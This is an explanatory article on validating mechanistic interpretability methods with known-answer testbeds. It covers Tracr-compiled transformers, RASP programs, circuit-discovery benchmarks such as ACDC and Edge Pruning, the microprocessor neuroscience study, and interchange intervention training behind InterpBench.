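# Testing Interpretability Methods on Models with Known Mechanisms

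## Why interpretability methods need cases with known answers

Interpretability research tries to work out how a neural network computes its outputs. A neural network is a large body of arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by an automatic training process. People design this process, but they do not write the procedure it produces and almost never understand it, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field.

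An interpretability method takes a trained network, usually with a set of inputs to run through it, and returns a description of something inside the network. The description might list the components behind a certain skill, or label a pattern in the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers hope to use such descriptions to predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations and to monitor it for signs of dangerous reasoning. Both uses depend on the description being true, but for an ordinary trained network, nobody knows the right answer to compare it with.

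One remedy is to use a testbed, which is a network or dataset whose builders know the right answer to an interpretability question beforehand. That answer is called the ground truth. In a known-answer test, researchers run a method on the testbed and score its output against the ground truth.

### A transformer at work on one sentence

Most language models are transformers. Given the text "The capital of Italy is", a transformer returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), with "Rome" among the most likely. The following account of this computation comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

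The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, which is a running total. Each layer computes something from the total and adds the result to it. The model computes its prediction from the final total at the last token, "is".

Two kinds of layer add to the residual stream. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token's residual stream to another's. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each token's stream separately, using many simple units called neurons. Since only attention moves information between tokens, at least one head must help carry information about "Italy" to "is". An MLP layer may then convert "Italy, capital wanted" into "Rome". This last step is a guess of the kind that interpretability methods are meant to generate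 and test.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the country in question being Italy. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the activations, and the further a vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. A language model must represent a great many properties, but its residual stream has only hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the directions overlap. This works as long as few features are active at once. Superposition also makes individual neurons hard to interpret, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things.

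A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small two-stage network used to separate overlapping features. The first stage turns an activation vector *x* into a long list of strengths *f*, and training pushes nearly all of them to zero for any given input. The second rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, *x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …. With luck, one of those directions is the Italy feature. The reconstruction is imperfect. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million directions into GPT-4, and the model's text prediction fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

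A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given task. Researchers look for circuits by changing components' activations and checking how the output changes. Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, an average, or its value on another input. If the network then ranks the correct answer lower, the component mattered. An interchange intervention can show more specifically what information a component carries. The researcher runs the network on "The capital of France is" but sets one component's activation to the value it took on "The capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", that component carries information about which country the prompt names. Sharkey and colleagues, who use this pair of prompts, point out that the swap can't detect information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a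 city.

### Why a plausible explanation is hard to check

Suppose a researcher reports that two heads and one MLP layer make up the circuit a model uses to name capital cities. The usual check is to ablate everything else and see whether the model still answers "Rome" when asked for the capital of Italy. Passing this check supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the lack of accepted measures for judging such explanations among the field's main problems.

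Many explanations can pass the same check. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, the logical function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every possible sub-network, and they found 85 that reproduced XOR perfectly. On average, each could be consistently read as a set of logic gates in 535.8 ways. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where each might be implemented. When tested with interchange interventions, 159 placements, including some for each algorithm, got a perfect score. Most of the explanations from the two searches contradict one another.

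As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may differ from these toy networks. Still, when more than 45,000 explanations tie for the best score, the score cannot identify the right one.

Ablation can also make a component that the network normally uses look unimportant, because redundant pathways may compensate for its removal. The label people give to a direction may also depend more on the examples they saw than on the network. Sharkey and colleagues describe a case in which annotators gave the same directions in the language model BERT very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from.

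Methods can also produce explanations when there is nothing to explain. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond, because they used standard statistics without correcting for the large number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from AI, in which every major family of methods has produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

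In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Another language model wrote a description of each learned direction, and they scored how well the description picked out the text on which the direction was active. In many settings the random copies scored about as well as the trained models, though the gap was wider for the smallest ones. The average score did not reflect a difference in what the directions tracked. Those from random networks mostly tracked one or a few particular tokens, while those from the later layers of trained networks were less tied to single words. Heap and colleagues add that a random network still passes on some of the structure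 of its input, so an SAE trained on one may still be describing something real.

A random network is the cheapest known-answer test available, because the right answer is that training has put no mechanism there. It exposes a method that finds something everywhere. It gives no indication of whether the method would find the right thing in a system that does have a mechanism, and for that a researcher needs a system that is complicated and fully understood at the same time. (The other common check, whether several methods agree, raises questions of its own.)

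### The microprocessor study

Neuroscientists tested their methods on a system with a known mechanism before interpretability researchers did. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard methods for studying brains to a computer chip. They were following a 2002 essay in which the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. They wanted something closer to a brain in complexity than a radio, so they chose the MOS 6502, from the processor family used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari video game system. Jonas told Science News, "Unlike anything in biology, we understand it on every level."

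An earlier project had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 main transistors accurately enough for a simulation to run real games. Jonas and Kording used Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's "behaviours", and simulated ten seconds of each with no player input. They could record the state of every transistor at every moment and break any of them, which is far more access than anyone has to a brain.

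They also knew what a good answer would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as an arithmetic unit that adds the contents of two registers (small stores that hold one number each). The arithmetic unit is built from adders, adders from logic gates, and each gate from a few transistors. Computer science undergraduates learn this in a course.

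Lesions came closest to what interpretability researchers call ablation. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and recorded whether the chip still drew the first frame of each of three games. Breaking any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and breaking any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. A further 200 were necessary for two of the games and 186 for exactly one. (The published counts add up to one more than the total.) The transistors that only one game needed belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, which one game happens to use while starting up and another does not. The results therefore don't show that the chip has transistors specialized for Donkey Kong, and the pattern would be unlikely to hold for other games. A later paper, *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, describes a more general problem with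 lesioning. Damage in one place can change activity in distant places that have no direct connection to it, so even an exhaustive series of single lesions may not isolate causes.

Tuning curves, which in neuroscience plot how often a neuron fires against some property of the stimulus, did worse. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn on the screen. A few transistors showed strong tuning. Five of these are among the published examples, and the chip's design shows that none of them deals directly with pixel brightness. The correlation probably arose because brightness and the chip's activity both vary between stages of the game.

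The third analysis was dimensionality reduction, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that summarises many signals as combinations of a few. Jonas and Kording used non-negative matrix factorisation, a variant that interpretability researchers have also applied to neural networks. They reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals, a number they picked by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. When they compared the six with 25 signals whose purpose they knew, some of the six matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and another matched the line that switches between reading and writing memory. These findings are correct, but they don't explain how the chip adds two numbers.

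A fourth result shows most clearly why the known answer was useful. The pair used Granger causality, a statistical test of whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another, to infer which parts of the chip affect which others. The test correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Nothing in the statistics distinguished the correct results from the errors, which could be identified only from the chip's design.

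Jonas and Kording offer several reasons why the methods fell short. Starting a game uses many functions at once, so a lesion that stops it reveals little about any one of them. Breaking transistors while the chip repeated a single arithmetic operation would have been more informative. The dimensionality reduction assumed that signals combine by simple addition, which is not how transistors work. No method looked for a hierarchy in which transistors make up gates and gates make up adders. A hypothesis would also have helped, since a researcher who suspects that the chip contains adders can look for them.

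Jonas and Kording proposed that neuroscientists test their methods on a simulated microprocessor, and on other engineered systems, before trusting them on brains. In a simulation, researchers can collect as much data as they want, run any experiment, and check whether an algorithm has recovered the true function. Jonas and Kording question whether a method that fails on a simple processor would work on a brain.

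Findings from a processor may not apply to a brain, and Jonas and Kording themselves urge caution about generalising. According to an article from Stanford University, nobody knows whether the brain divides into a hierarchy of modules as the chip does, so an analysis that recovers the chip's hierarchy might find nothing comparable in the brain. Jonas and Kording argue that most of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it is smaller, deterministic, and built from one type of transistor, where the brain has hundreds of types of neuron.

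That answer seems right about failures. A method that wrongly finds a brightness detector in a chip can presumably make the same mistake elsewhere. But no method succeeded on the chip, so the study gives no evidence that success there would predict success elsewhere. Apart from the arrows and the matched signals, its verdict also depends on a judgement about what counts as understanding.

### Four kinds of testbed

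A games processor is a poor stand-in for a transformer because engineers laid it out by hand rather than training it. Interpretability researchers have instead built testbeds from neural networks and their activations, in four main ways.

The most direct way to get a model with a known mechanism is to write its weights. Tracr, a compiler, does this by translating a short program into a working transformer, and the program is then the ground truth. For *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) wanted networks more like ordinary ones, so they trained transformers as usual but used interchange interventions during training to steer the computation into a circuit they had specified.

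Researchers can test feature-finding methods without a working model by generating artificial activations from features they choose. Heap and colleagues did this on a very small scale, representing three features in two dimensions. Specifying the whole mechanism of a full-sized language model is impractical, so researchers use extra training to add a behaviour, such as a response to a secret trigger, and check whether a method uncovers it.

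| Kind of testbed | How researchers make it | What it makes known |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled weights | A compiler turns a program into a transformer's weights | Each step of the computation and the component that performs it |
| Training towards a specified circuit | Training rewards the network for computing its answer through chosen components | Which components carry out which steps, but not the exact weights |
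| Artificial activations with known features | A generator mixes chosen feature directions into vectors | The features, their directions and when each is active |
| Planted behaviours | Extra training gives a model a chosen trait, trigger or rule | What the model does and when, but not how its weights produce it |

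## Transformers compiled from programs

Jonas and Kording could check their results because they had the chip's design. Researchers can do the same with a transformer if they write its program first and compile it into weights. Nearly all the tests below use Tracr, a compiler that Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built at Google DeepMind. It accepts programs in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers*.

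### The RASP language

A RASP program works on a whole sequence at once. Its variables are called sequence operations, or s-ops, and each one returns a value for every position in the input. The two built-in s-ops are `tokens` and `indices`. On the input "hello", `tokens` returns h, e, l, l, o and `indices` returns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

The simplest instructions change the value at each position without using values from other positions. For example, multiplying `indices` by three gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. These elementwise operations correspond to a transformer's MLP layers, which also process each token's residual stream separately.

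Two instructions move information between positions, and together they correspond to an attention head. The first, `select`, compares every pair of positions and returns a selector, a grid of true and false values that marks which positions each position reads from. The second, `aggregate`, averages an s-op over the selected positions. If an s-op holds 10, 20, 30 and the selector marks the first two positions for the last one, the result at the last position is 15. An attention head computes a weighted average over positions, and a selector is the special case where the selected positions get equal weight and the rest get none.

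RASP has no loops that run for as long as the input requires, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A program must compute even the length of its input. It puts a 1 at the first position and a 0 everywhere else, averages over the whole sequence, and takes the reciprocal. For "hey" the average is 1/3, so the length is 3. To reverse "hey", each position then selects the position whose index is the length minus its own index minus one, and copies the token there. Reversal therefore needs two rounds of attention, one to compute the length and one to copy the tokens.

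Weiss and colleagues used RASP to work out how many layers and heads a task should need, and left it to others to construct the weights. They also trained ordinary transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks. The best run on each task reached about 96% accuracy or higher, but the attention patterns clearly matched the RASP program on only one task, counting how often each token occurs, and partly matched it on reversal. Networks with one layer fewer than the sorting program called for sorted just as well, apparently by exploiting the small alphabet and counting each symbol. Training therefore often finds a different way to do a task from the one the RASP program describes.

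### From program to weights

Lindner and colleagues' main example is a program called `frac_prevs`, which computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". It has three lines:

- `is_x = (tokens == "x")` marks each position with 1 if its token is "x" and 0 otherwise.
- `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` makes each position select itself and everything before it.
- `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages the marks over the selected positions.

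Tracr compiles a program in six steps.

1. It traces the program into a graph that shows which operations depend on which.
2. It works out every value that each s-op could take. This is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed. `is_x`, for instance, can only be 0 or 1.
3. It translates each operation separately, using a library of hand-designed parts. Elementwise operations become MLPs, and each select-aggregate pair becomes an attention head. An MLP that handles categories works as a lookup table, while one that handles numbers approximates the required function with straight-line pieces.
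4. It assigns the parts to layers. Each part must come after everything it depends on, and attention and MLP layers must alternate. Tracr uses rules of thumb here, so the model is correct but sometimes has more layers than it needs.
5. It lays out the residual stream, giving every s-op its own dimensions, which no other s-op uses anywhere in the network.
6. It converts the result into the weight matrices of a standard transformer.

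Until the last step of compilation, the model is written in Craft, an intermediate language that labels every dimension of the residual stream. These labels make the compiled model useful for testing because they identify what each number in the network represents.

Tracr supports nearly all of the RASP language. A program can't combine two selectors with "and" or "or", because a single attention head has no simple equivalent. The programmer must also declare each s-op as either categorical, which uses one dimension per possible value, or numerical, which stores the number in a single dimension. Every input must begin with a special marker token. Lindner and colleagues could still compile programs for all of Weiss and colleagues' tasks, after rewriting a few of the programs.

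### Working through one input

The compiled `frac_prevs` model has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input: the token's identity, its position, and a constant 1 that later layers use in their arithmetic. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, and start at zero. The table shows ten dimensions after the model processes "xacx". The remaining four, including the one for the token "b", are zero at every position in this input.

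| Dimension | What writes it | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens:x` | Input embedding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `tokens:a` | Input embedding | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `tokens:c` | Input embedding | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `indices:0` | Input embedding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `indices:1` | Input embedding | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `indices:2` | Input embedding | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `indices:3` | Input embedding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
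| `one` | Input embedding | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `is_x` | First MLP layer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | Second attention layer | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The model has four layers. The first is an attention layer that does nothing, because the architecture requires one there. The first MLP layer then reads the token dimensions and writes 1, 0, 0, 1 into `is_x`.

The second attention layer does the averaging. At the third position, which holds "c", the selector picks out the first three positions. By default Tracr gives each selected position a score of 100, each unselected position a score of 0, and the marker at the start of the input a score of 50. The softmax function turns these scores into weights by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total. Each selected position therefore gets a weight of *e*¹⁰⁰ / (3*e*¹⁰⁰ + *e*⁵⁰ + 1), which is 1/3 for all practical purposes. The head multiplies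 these weights by the values of `is_x` and gets 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3. At the last position it averages 1, 0, 0 and 1, which gives 1/2. (The marker is there for positions that select nothing. Softmax weights must add up to one, so the attention has to go somewhere.)

The final MLP layer does nothing, and the model reads its output from the `frac_prevs` dimension. Anyone testing an interpretability method on this network knows which component computes each variable, where the result is stored, and which later component uses it.

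### Compressing a compiled model

Giving every variable its own dimension is convenient for testing, but features in ordinary networks probably overlap. Lindner and colleagues therefore tried to compress compiled models into fewer dimensions, to study superposition and to make the models more realistic.

They added a single matrix *W* that compresses the original *D* dimensions into a smaller number *d*. Every layer writes to the compressed stream through *W* and reads from it through the transpose of *W*, which approximately reverses the compression. They trained only *W*, using a loss that penalised wrong outputs and any difference between the compressed and original models in the output of each layer. The second penalty was meant to keep the computation the same.

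Lindner and colleagues could compress the `frac_prevs` model from 14 dimensions to about six with almost no loss of performance. They examined an eight-dimensional version to see how the variables shared space. The three variables that the calculation depends on (`tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`) mostly had their own dimensions. The model had dropped the dimensions for "a", "b" and "c", which the calculation doesn't require it to distinguish. The position variables overlapped with one another. This overlap does little harm, since each token has only one position and two position variables are never active together. These results fit what researchers had seen in much smaller toy models of superposition.

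The directions for `is_x` and `tokens:x`, which carry almost the same information, partly overlapped. This finding was new, and earlier toy models could not have shown it because they had no variables computed from other variables. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to summarise data in fewer dimensions, did not separate the necessary variables from the unnecessary ones as the trained compression did. PCA keeps whatever varies most in the activations, whether or not a later layer uses it.

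The second case study, which went less smoothly, used a program that sorts a list of distinct numbers by counting how many numbers are smaller than each one. In the list 3, 1, 2, the number 3 has two smaller numbers, so it belongs at position 2, counting from zero. The compiled model does the counting with an attention head that spreads its weight equally over the start marker and the smaller numbers. The marker's share is 1/(1 + *w*), where *w* is the count. For the number 3, that share is 1/3, and an MLP recovers the count as 1/(1/3) − 1 = 2. The original model then stores this target position as a category, with one dimension for each possible position.

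After compression the model still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original, where 1 means the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the target position, which the compressed model seems to store as a single number instead of a category. Training had changed the mechanism even though it adjusted only one matrix and the loss penalised departures from the original. The compiler's labels were therefore no longer an exact ground truth, and Lindner and colleagues considered this a setback for adding compression to Tracr. Gupta and colleagues' *INTERPBENCH* also aims for realistic weights, but it retrains whole networks to follow Tracr circuits.

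### A larger supply of programs

Two or three compiled models are too few to calibrate a method, and RASP is awkward to write. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 RASP programs with their compiled transformers. Thurnherr and Scheurer tried to generate the programs with language models. Given a description of RASP, 20 examples and five attempts at each task, GPT-4-turbo wrote correct programs for 57 of 101 tasks, compared with 96% of the same tasks in Python. Most of the correct RASP programs were short. Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the remaining programs by hand. They attributed the weak results to the scarcity of RASP in training data and expected later models to do better.

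Most of the programs use three to ten RASP functions, though the longest uses 43. The largest compiled model has 2.7 million parameters. Each program had to pass five checks. Thurnherr and Scheurer compared its outputs with those of an equivalent Python function on 1,000 inputs, then ran the compiled transformer on the same inputs. The second comparison is necessary because Tracr does not convert every valid program into an equivalent network.

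In 2026, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* used 30 of these programs as starting points for networks with more ordinary weights, and kept the eight whose retrained models passed its check.

### What circuit-finding methods recovered

Most known-answer tests on compiled transformers have focused on circuit discovery, in which an algorithm looks for the connections that a task depends on. Each connection, called an edge, runs from one component to a later component that can read its output.

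Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced one such algorithm, ACDC, in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards through the edges. At each one, it replaces the edge's value with the value from a different, "corrupted" input and measures how much the model's output changes. If the change is below a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. The remaining edges are the proposed circuit.

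Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two Tracr models, the `frac_prevs` model and one that reverses a list. They also tested adapted versions of two older methods: Subnetwork Probing, which learns through training which components it can switch off, and HISP, which ranks components by estimated importance. For each method, they varied the threshold and measured the share of true edges it found and the share of other edges it wrongly included. The area under the resulting curve (AUC) summarises both, and a perfect method scores 1. Random guessing normally scores 0.5, but Conmy and colleagues interpolated pessimistically between their measured points, so a poor method can score much lower.

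They ran everything twice, once replacing values with those from a corrupted input and once replacing them with zeros.

| Method | `frac_prevs`, corrupted input | `frac_prevs`, zeros | Reversal, corrupted input | Reversal, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| Subnetwork Probing | 0.525 | 0.829 | 0.193 | 0.801 |
| HISP | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.577 | 0.577 |

In the table, ACDC works perfectly with zeros and badly with corrupted inputs, but choosing zeros on the basis of these compiled models would have given worse results on GPT-2 Small. Conmy and colleagues preferred corrupted inputs for trained models because zeros can push a network into states it never normally enters, and their own results on GPT-2 Small supported that preference. In one task, the model had to supply the recipient's name in sentences where two named people go somewhere together and one gives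 something to the other. Measured against the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand, ACDC scored 0.869 with corrupted inputs and 0.539 with zeros.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the ground truth was at fault. In the `frac_prevs` model, the averaging head receives an edge directly from the input. The head uses only the position information on that edge, and needs it to determine which tokens count as previous. Position information is the same for every input, since the first token is at position 0 whether the text is "xacx" or "caxa". Swapping in the value from another input changes nothing that the head uses, so ACDC correctly deletes the edge. Replacing the value with zeros destroys the position information, and the model fails.

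Whether the edge belongs to the circuit therefore depends on the kind of ablation. Conmy and colleagues had scored every method against the circuit for zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the circuit for ablation with corrupted inputs, and adapted the two older methods to work on edges instead of whole components, all three methods recovered both circuits perfectly.

The same issue may explain part of the reversal on GPT-2. The researchers who found the name-completion circuit by hand used averages over other prompts, which, like corrupted inputs, preserve whatever the prompts have in common. A method that uses zeros would look worse against that circuit even if it were working properly. Even in the compiled model, where the program determines what the network computes, which edges count as the circuit depends on how edges are removed.

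Later methods have also performed well on compiled models. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, used training to find a small set of edges that preserves the model's output. Their method recovered both of Conmy and colleagues' circuits perfectly when it replaced the activations along removed edges with zeros. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a perfect AUC on four Tracr programs, and *Circuit Compositions* (2024) reports finding every neuron in the circuits of four compiled string functions.

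With so many perfect scores, these models can no longer show which method is better. ACDC and Edge Pruning tie on them when both use zeros, but differ widely on GPT-2 Small. Bhaskar and colleagues had each method remove about 96.6% of GPT-2 Small's edges, then measured how much the remaining circuit's predictions differed from the full model's on a harder version of the name task. With 200 examples to learn from, the difference was 0.25 for Edge Pruning and 0.92 for ACDC. This score is a proxy, because a circuit can match a model's outputs without matching its mechanism, as Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge. It still reveals a difference between the methods that does not appear on the two compiled models.

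### Two programs for one function

Compilers can also produce two networks that behave identically but work differently, which is hard to arrange by training. In *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, Lžičař (2026) wrote two RASP programs that check whether the previous token is "a" and the current token is "b". One program checks each condition separately and then combines the results, while the other computes the answer more directly. Lžičař compiled both and ran them on all 30 sequences of up to four tokens. Their outputs matched at all 98 positions, so no test of outputs alone could tell them apart.

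Lžičař then tested whether a measure based on interventions could be used to identify the variables that the compiler had used. For each of four intermediate variables, Lžičař ablated the two directions in the residual stream that carry it and recorded how the outputs changed. Lžičař then measured how well adjusting the strength of various pairs of directions could account for that change on sequences not used for fitting. The compiler's own pair accounted for it exactly, apart from rounding error. Pairs belonging to other variables left a relative error of at least 0.67, while the best of 500 random pairs left much smaller errors, between 0.009 and 0.058.

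The measure failed in other conditions. At the final output of each program, all 500 random pairs did as well as the correct one. When Lžičař let the two directions in each pair mix freely, the correct pair no longer stood out for three of the four variables. The test also used the compiler's labels to define the change that the candidates had to explain. The test therefore shows that the measure can recognise the right variables when someone supplies them, which is easier than finding them in a network without labels.

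### How compiled models differ from trained ones

A compiled transformer is easier to interpret than a trained one. Most of its weights are zero. Each variable has its own part of the residual stream, and usually its own labelled dimensions, so a researcher can often read the values directly off the activations. A method could rely on these properties and then fail on a network that lacks them. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the residual stream so that variables no longer line up with individual dimensions. This would make the variables harder to see by simple inspection, but they would remain just as separate.

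Tracr also simplifies the architecture by leaving out layer normalisation, which in ordinary transformers rescales the residual stream before each layer processes it. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) notes that Tracr also differs from current language models in relying on constant terms in the MLP layers, which many newer models omit, and on fixed position labels, where newer models instead rotate vectors according to position.

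The programs are also narrow. RASP suits tasks with one definite answer at each position, such as sorting or checking brackets. Language models produce probabilities, and many of their known circuits make some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less. RASP's all-or-nothing selectors can't favour one position slightly over another, as real attention can. Each compiled model also does a single task, and nobody expects to write a full language model in RASP, so researchers can't use compiled models to test whether a method separates the circuit for one task from the machinery for all the others.

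For these reasons Lindner and colleagues regard success on a compiled model as a minimum bar for a method. Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret Tracr's simpler ones, so failing on them counts against it. That seems right as a presumption, but there are exceptions. Lindner and colleagues note that a method might rely on something that real models have and compiled ones lack. For example, a method that finds a circuit by comparing inputs that use it with inputs that don't has nothing to compare in a network that only does one thing. ACDC's low scores also did not come from a flaw in the method. A failure on a compiled model therefore needs a diagnosis before it counts against a method, and the known program makes that diagnosis possible.

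Some recent work tries to place known programs in more realistic networks. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) trained a pretrained language model to reproduce the internal representations of a Tracr model, embedding a known algorithm in an otherwise ordinary network. *A CPU Inside an LLM* describes writing exact circuits directly into a pretrained model's weights without any training. Such models could show whether a method can find a known mechanism among many unknown ones, though a handwritten circuit might stand out among trained weights.

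Other researchers work in the opposite direction, from weights back to programs. Thurnherr and Scheurer mention two projects from 2024 that generated many random RASP programs, compiled them, and trained a second network to recover each program from the compiled weights. The correct program is always known, but randomly assembled programs seldom resemble useful algorithms.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, applied the idea to small transformers trained in the ordinary way. They first rewrote the whole network as a program in a version of RASP that allows graded attention. This rewriting is exact if a simpler linear step can replace the network's layer normalisation, but the program grows exponentially with the number of layers. They then pruned every part that made little difference to the output and, where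 the behaviour allowed it, replaced learned components with simple ones, such as "same token" or "one position earlier". They accepted the result if it made the same predictions as the network on at least 90% of inputs.

The method often produced short, readable programs for networks that could handle longer inputs than they had seen in training. One program found the most common token by counting, and another checked brackets by tracking how many were open. The method failed on networks that could not handle longer inputs, which Huang and colleagues suspect rely on more tangled mechanisms. So at least some small trained transformers seem to work roughly like RASP programs, which makes tests on compiled models somewhat relevant to trained models. But this evidence is weaker than a known-answer test because nobody wrote these programs in advance. Huang and colleagues judge a recovered program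 mainly by whether it reproduces the network's predictions, and in Méloux and colleagues' XOR networks, dozens of different circuits could do that perfectly.

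## Networks trained to follow a specified circuit

A compiled transformer's mechanism is fully known, but its weights are unrealistic, and when Lindner and colleagues compressed one to make it more realistic, its mechanism changed. Researchers can instead train a network by gradient descent, as developers train language models, and add a penalty whenever its internal steps depart from a chosen program. The program still serves as the ground truth. But the network follows it only as closely as the penalty forces it to, so researchers have to check that the network matches the program before they use it to test interpretability methods.

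### Interchange intervention training

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the basic technique to give networks a structure that people already understood, not to build testbeds. In one of its tasks, a handwritten digit in the corner of an image determines which of three other digits the network should report. Networks trained to follow that rule internally did better on unfamiliar combinations of digits than networks trained in other ways.

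The technique requires a high-level model, which is a short program or diagram of causes whose variables have known meanings, and a map that assigns each variable to some part of the network, such as an attention head. Training then applies the same interchange intervention to both and penalises the network if the results differ. Write IntInv(*M*, *b*, *s*, *V*) for the output of model *M* on a base input *b* when part *V* is set to the value it takes on a source input *s*. If *H* is the high-level model, *N* the network, and Π(*V*) the part of the network that the map assigns to variable *V*, the loss is

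*L*(IIT) = Σ Loss( IntInv(*H*, *b*, *s*, *V*), IntInv(*N*, *b*, *s*, Π(*V*)) )

The sum runs over pairs of inputs, and Loss is any standard measure of the difference between two outputs. The high-level model determines the correct result of each swap, and gradient descent adjusts the network to match it.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes AND. The high-level model has one variable for each input, and the network has two hidden units to match. The first unit equals 0.45 times the first input plus 0.05 times the second, and the second equals 0.05 times the first input plus 0.5 times the second. The network outputs "true" if the two units add up to more than 1, which happens only when both inputs are 1, so its outputs are always correct.

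When the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), replacing the first unit's base value with its source value should give "true", because both variables in the high-level model are then 1. In the network, the units are then 0.45 and 0.5, which add up to 0.95, and the answer is "false". The network and the high-level model disagree on six of the 32 possible swaps because each unit also depends slightly on the input that belongs to the other. The share of swaps on which they agree, which Geiger and colleagues call the interchange intervention accuracy, is 81.25%. A single training update raised it to 100% and left the network's ordinary outputs unchanged.

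If the loss reaches zero, every swap of a mapped part has the same effect in the network as in the high-level model. This guarantee does not cover unmapped parts of the network.

### Components outside the map

Gupta and colleagues show that components left out of the supposed ground-truth circuit can still affect a network's output. Their example is a network that should compute 3*x* + 2 and has three components, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose the circuit component computes 3*x*, the other two compute *x* and 2 − *x*, and the network adds the results. For *x* = 5 it gets 15 + 5 − 3 = 17, which is correct. Setting the circuit component to its value for *x* = 1 gives 3 + 5 − 3 = 5, which is what the high-level model predicts, so the network passes every test in the original training method. But setting the second component to its value for *x* = 1 instead lowers the total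 from 17 to 13.

Their strict version of the training, SIIT, adds a loss for exactly this case:

*L*(strict) = Σ Loss( *y*, IntInv(*N*, *b*, *s*, *W*) )

Here *W* is a component that the map leaves out and *y* is the correct output for the base input *b*. In the example, training would penalise the difference between 13 and 17. A third loss, the ordinary one for runs without swaps, keeps the network's normal answers correct.

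Gupta and colleagues point out that the strict loss still allows a component outside the circuit to add the same amount on every input, since replacing a constant with the same constant changes nothing. For example, in a model that computes 3*x* + 2, the circuit might compute 3*x* while an outside component always adds the 2.

### InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues used strict training to build InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers. For 85 of them, the high-level model is a Tracr transformer compiled from a short program. They generated 26 of these programs with GPT-4 and took the other 59 from TracrBench. The tasks include finding the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", removing consecutive duplicates, and detecting spam keywords.

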